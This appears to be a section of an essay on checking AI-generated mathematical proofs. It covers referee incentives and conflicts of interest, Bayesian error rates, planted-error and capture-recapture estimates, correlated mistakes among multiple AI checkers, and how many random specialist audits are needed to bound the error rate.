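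At an assumed $100 an hour, refereeing OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would cost about $5.8 million, which a large AI company could afford. But in a field with three experts, more money can only buy more of their time, leaving them less for their own research. Paying referees a bonus for each reported error would encourage false alarms, and paying one for each approved paper would encourage careless approvals. Hourly pay avoids both problems but rewards slow work.

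Credit may matter more to academics than money. The mathematicians who checked the unit distance proof got a paper with their names on it, while journal referees usually stay anonymous. The computer scientist who wrote his own proof fell behind on other work, but he had a new proof to show for it. He would have had much less to show if he had spent that time confirming the AI's proof, so specialists have a reason to prove results again instead of checking them.

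Trombetti suggests recording separately who generated a result, who verified it and who made it understandable. That would be a good start if the record also included what each person checked, so that a mathematician who confirmed one estimate does not get credit or blame for the whole theorem.

### Who chooses the checkers?

The company that wants a result confirmed often chooses who will confirm it. OpenAI contacted the mathematicians who checked the unit distance proof. One of them, Litt, is not involved with the company, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, and there is no sign that anyone was biased. But a company can also choose which results to submit. Wood warns in the unit distance paper that readers see this success without seeing all the times an AI system wrongly claimed to have a proof.

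The cryptography panel raises similar questions. Steve Weis, who announced it, works at Anthropic, and the panel went on to assess Anthropic's results. He said it was an independent group, not an Anthropic one, and its 21 members serve in a personal capacity. But Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, found nothing on the panel's website about how it chooses cases, and the panel's statement does not name the members who saw Anthropic's results early. Its independence would be easier to judge if it published a rule for choosing cases and a list of who checked what.

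Panels can't avoid every conflict of interest, because specialist fields are small. The Cryptography Incident Review Group includes Aggarwal and Green, who both commented on Chen's paper in 2024, and Vadim Lyubashevsky, who helped Smart understand the paper's limits. In a field with only two or three experts, one may have written a theorem the proof cites and another may be trying to prove the same result, so a journal that excluded everyone with a conflict could have no reviewers left.

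Such an editor could ask the conflicted experts narrower questions. An expert who proved a cited lemma can say whether it needs a prime number of hours on the clock and give the page number, so that an outsider can check. Asking the same expert whether the whole proof is correct is riskier, because an outsider can't easily check the answer. If the editor has to ask anyway, the expert's report should disclose the conflict and give specific reasons, so that a mathematician in a neighbouring field can test at least some of them.

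## How can anyone estimate the errors that every check missed?

Some wrong proofs will pass every check, even after specialists have answered the questions that reach them. Nobody can count these proofs directly, but an editor or an AI company can estimate their number. The usual methods all rest on assumptions about which errors a check can catch, and errors that only specialists can see tend to violate those assumptions.

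### What passing a check means

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 proofs and 100 of them are wrong. A check catches 60% of the wrong proofs and also rejects 20% of the sound ones. Then 40 wrong proofs and 720 sound ones pass, so about 5% of the 760 proofs that pass are wrong.

This is an example of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence. Passing the check roughly halves a proof's chance of being wrong, from 10% to 5%. But most of the proofs the check rejects, 180 of 240, are sound.

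The result also depends on how many proofs were wrong to begin with. If 300 of the 1,000 were wrong, 120 of them would pass along with 560 sound ones, so about 18% of the accepted proofs would be wrong. To judge how far to trust a proof that passed, a reader therefore needs to know how often the system that wrote it makes mistakes, as well as how many errors the checker catches. The rate of mistakes varied a lot between the systems in First Proof's June test.

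### Testing a check on known errors

The figure of 60% has to come from a test on known errors. One way to get known errors is to plant them, as medical journals have done to test their reviewers. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) credits Mills with using planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain in software. If a reviewer finds 15 of 20 planted errors, she has found 75% of them. If she also finds 9 real errors, and these are 75% of the real ones, there are 12 real errors in all and 3 are left.

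This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Briand and colleagues cite an objection that planted software defects are much easier to find. If our reviewer finds only 45% of real errors, then the 9 she found come from a total of 20, and 11 are left instead of 3.

Language models can now plant errors in large numbers, and *FLAWS* (2025) uses them to do this in peer-reviewed papers. *K2-Horizon* accepts that inserting errors is effective but objects that it can produce "esoteric or unnatural errors" that would not arise in practice, so its own test relies mainly on authors' corrections.

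Errata like these are real mistakes, and some are serious. For one paper that Barkallah and colleagues collected, according to the correction, the proof of Lemma 5 is wrong and the authors don't know whether the main result is true. But errata are not a random sample of errors, because they exclude any that nobody has noticed yet.

Errata also come mostly from human authors, who may make different mistakes from an AI system. Han (2026) argues in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* that a checker should be tested on errors made by the system it will check. Han cites Tsui's finding that 14 open models let through, on average, 64.5% of the errors in their own answers, although they caught the same errors when these came from an outside source. The errors that referees marked in First Proof are closer to what Han recommends, but Barkallah and colleagues' set of them is small.

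Measured recall also depends on the mix of errors in the test set. Suppose that 40% of the errors in AI-written proofs are specialist-only, and that a checker finds 10% of these and 90% of the others. Its true recall is 58%. If only 10% of the errors in the test set are specialist-only, its measured recall will be 82%. In our batch of 1,000 proofs, people would expect 18 of the 100 wrong proofs to pass, but 42 would.

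Specialists could plant more realistic errors by making small changes to correct AI-written proofs. For example, they could delete the condition that a clock has a prime number of hours, or change "almost every" to "every", the mistake ChatGPT made in First Proof's Problem 5. This would take specialists' time, but the same errors could test many checkers, at least until the answers ended up in a model's training data.

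### What two reviewers' overlap reveals

Capture-recapture, a method from biology, can estimate the number of unseen errors without planting any. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch some more. If a third of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a third of the fish in the lake.

Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, traces the version for proofreaders to the mathematician George Pólya. Suppose one reviewer finds 8 errors in a long proof, another finds 6, and 4 of these are the same. The first reviewer found 4 of the second reviewer's 6 errors, or two thirds. If she also found two thirds of all the errors, her 8 come from a total of 12. In general, if the reviewers find a and b errors with c in common, then

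total ≈ ab/c = (8 × 6)/4 = 12.

Together they found 10 different errors, so about 2 are unseen. Weisstein's *Proofreading Mistakes* gives a direct formula for the number of unseen errors, (a − c)(b − c)/c, which here is (4 × 2)/4 = 2.

The method assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all errors are equally easy to find, but real errors vary in difficulty. Suppose a proof has 10 easy errors and 10 hard ones, and each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding each easy error and a 20% chance of finding each hard one. On average, each reviewer finds 10 errors, and they have 6.8 in common, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives a total of about 15 errors instead of 20. The reviewers seem to have found nearly everything because they found many of the same easy errors.

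Briand and colleagues tried several versions of the method on data from software professionals at NASA, who had looked for defects in documents such as the requirements for a cash machine. With fewer than four reviewers, no version was accurate enough, and some substantially underestimated the number of defects. For larger groups, they recommend a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also report that the method underestimates how many defects remain, and propose a correction based on experience. Mathematics journals often have only one referee check the proof, so they usually couldn't use the method.

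The estimate is least reliable when only specialists can see some of the errors. Suppose the proof in the first example contains 8 more errors that neither reviewer could have seen, so there are 20 in all. These errors don't affect a, b or c, so the estimate is still 12, and the reviewers think 2 errors are left when there are 10. Adding more non-specialist reviewers would not help. A hundred of them might find all 12 visible errors and agree on nearly every one, and the formula would then give an estimate of no errors left.

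A specialist and an outsider would make a better pair, but the formula could then overestimate the number of errors. If each finds 6 errors and only one is the same, the estimate is 36. The overlap might be small only because the two notice different things.

### Why more checks stop helping

In this example, 40% of the errors are visible only to specialists. If general checks, whether by people or by AI, never catch those errors, general checks can catch at most 60% of all errors, however many checks are run.

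Suppose each general check catches a random 70% of the errors it can see, which amounts to 42% of all errors. Someone who measured that 42% and assumed that every error was equally likely to be caught would expect the results in the middle column of this table.

| Number of general checks | Errors caught, as expected | Errors caught in fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 42% |
| 2 | 66% | 55% |
| 3 | 80% | 58% |
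| 5 | 93% | 60% |
| 10 | more than 99% | 60% |

The second check is worth having, but the fourth and fifth catch almost no new errors. After five checks, this person would think 7% of the errors remained, when 40% actually did.

Han proves a general version of this. The errors that get past one check are disproportionately the ones such checks tend to miss, so the next check tends to catch a smaller share of them. If every check of a certain kind misses some of the same errors, adding more checks of that kind can't raise the reliability of what passes above a certain limit. In our batch, suppose 40 of the 100 wrong proofs always pass. Even if the checks never rejected a sound proof, the accepted proofs would include 900 sound ones and those 40 wrong ones, so a little over 4% would be wrong however many checks they had passed.

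This matters even when errors aren't completely invisible. In one of Han's examples, half of an AI system's answers are wrong and each check accepts 30% of the wrong ones on average. If the checks were independent, 0.24% of the answers that passed five of them would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between the checks' mistakes, the figure is 4.7%, about 20 times as high. These numbers come from a mathematical model that nobody has fitted to research proofs.

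Extra checks can increase the share of accepted proofs that are wrong. Suppose each check rejects 20% of the sound proofs that reach it. After five checks, only about 295 of the 900 sound proofs remain, along with the same 40 wrong ones. About 12% of the accepted proofs are then wrong, compared with 10% before any checks. Han shows that this can happen whenever the number of sound proofs falls faster than the number of errors that fool the checks.

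### How similar are the mistakes?

Most measurements of this come from AI models on tasks much easier than refereeing. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If the average correlation between two models' errors is r, then k models are worth about

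k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. Kohli found that r was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more models of this sort could never bring the figure above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, though independent models would have been expected to do this less than once. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. The equivalent figure for the human annotators was 5.8, so people's mistakes were less alike than the models'.

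Other studies have also found that models' errors are correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

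Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. These models are now old, but the trend gives little reason to expect newer ones to make less similar errors.

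Shared conventions seem to be one reason models make the same errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a chemistry question on which four models all gave an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram. The other errors that all four shared also came from a common convention or rule of thumb. Many of the mathematical errors that only specialists can see also involve conventions, such as what a field means by a "solution".

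However, some evidence suggests that different checks miss different errors. *Theoria* (2026) compares three ways of checking answers, one of which rewrites the reasoning step by step while the other two judge it as a whole. At least one method failed on fifteen problems, but all three failed on only two. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different company's model found 56.7%. The study was small and had one author, and two reviews by the other company's model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the second model may just have been better at the task.

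A much better checker can find more errors than several different ones combined. In the *K2-Horizon* test, six open models together found 526 of the 717 known issues, and GPT-6 Astra found 555 on its own.

The NASA data are an indirect sign that human reviewers tend to find the same defects. Capture-recapture underestimates the number of defects when reviewers overlap in this way, and it did so there. Two mathematicians from outside a field can both miss a condition that neither has heard of, even if they are independent in every other way.

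### Random audits by specialists

Only specialists can find out how many specialist-only errors have got through, but they don't need to check every proof. An editor can choose some of the accepted proofs at random, have specialists check them thoroughly, and use the share they find to be wrong as an estimate for the rest. This works even if all the earlier checks missed the same kinds of error, because the proofs are chosen at random.

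Suppose 1% of the accepted proofs are wrong. The chance that n randomly chosen proofs are all sound is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches 299. So if specialists audit about 300 randomly chosen proofs and find no errors, the editor can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. At the same confidence, ruling out a 5% error rate takes 59 clean audits, and ruling out 0.1% takes nearly 3,000.

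These numbers hold only if the audits find no errors. If the specialists find one wrong proof among 300, the best estimate of the error rate is 0.3%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.6%.

At 40 hours each, 300 audits would take one person about six working years, compared with about 30 for refereeing all of OpenAI's October manuscripts twice. For a batch of that size, fewer than 300 audits would be enough, because the specialists would be reading a large part of it. If they found no errors in a sample of 225 manuscripts, they could say with 95% confidence that at most seven of the 722 were wrong.

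AI checkers can't replace most of this work. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when an AI judge is no more capable than the model it is judging, its verdicts can at most halve the number of reliable human labels needed. If that limit applies to checking proofs, such a judge might reduce 300 audits to 150 at best.

Auditing single steps would take less work, but the result would be much less informative, because even a low error rate per step adds up over a long proof.

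Specialists miss errors too. If they catch only 80% of the wrong proofs they audit, ruling out an error rate of 1% takes 373 clean audits instead of 299. An editor could have two specialists audit some of the same proofs and use capture-recapture to estimate how many errors they missed. The method should work better with specialists than with outsiders, since both reviewers can see the specialist-only errors. The specialists would need to record which errors each found. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that knowing which defects both inspectors caught should make the estimate more precise.

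An audit's results also apply only to the group of proofs that was sampled. A clean result for one AI system's proofs in number theory is weak evidence about its proofs in geometry, or about the work of the model that replaces it a few months later. The sample has to stay random. If specialists choose the proofs that interest them, or the editor audits only suspicious-looking ones, the error rate among those proofs may be quite different from the rate among the rest.

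The hardest proofs to audit are those that almost nobody is qualified to read. Suppose an editor draws a sample of 300 proofs, finds specialists for 270, and all 270 turn out to be sound. If half of the other 30 are wrong, the error rate in the whole sample is 5%. The editor should report those 30 as unknown, not replace them with proofs for which specialists are easier to find.
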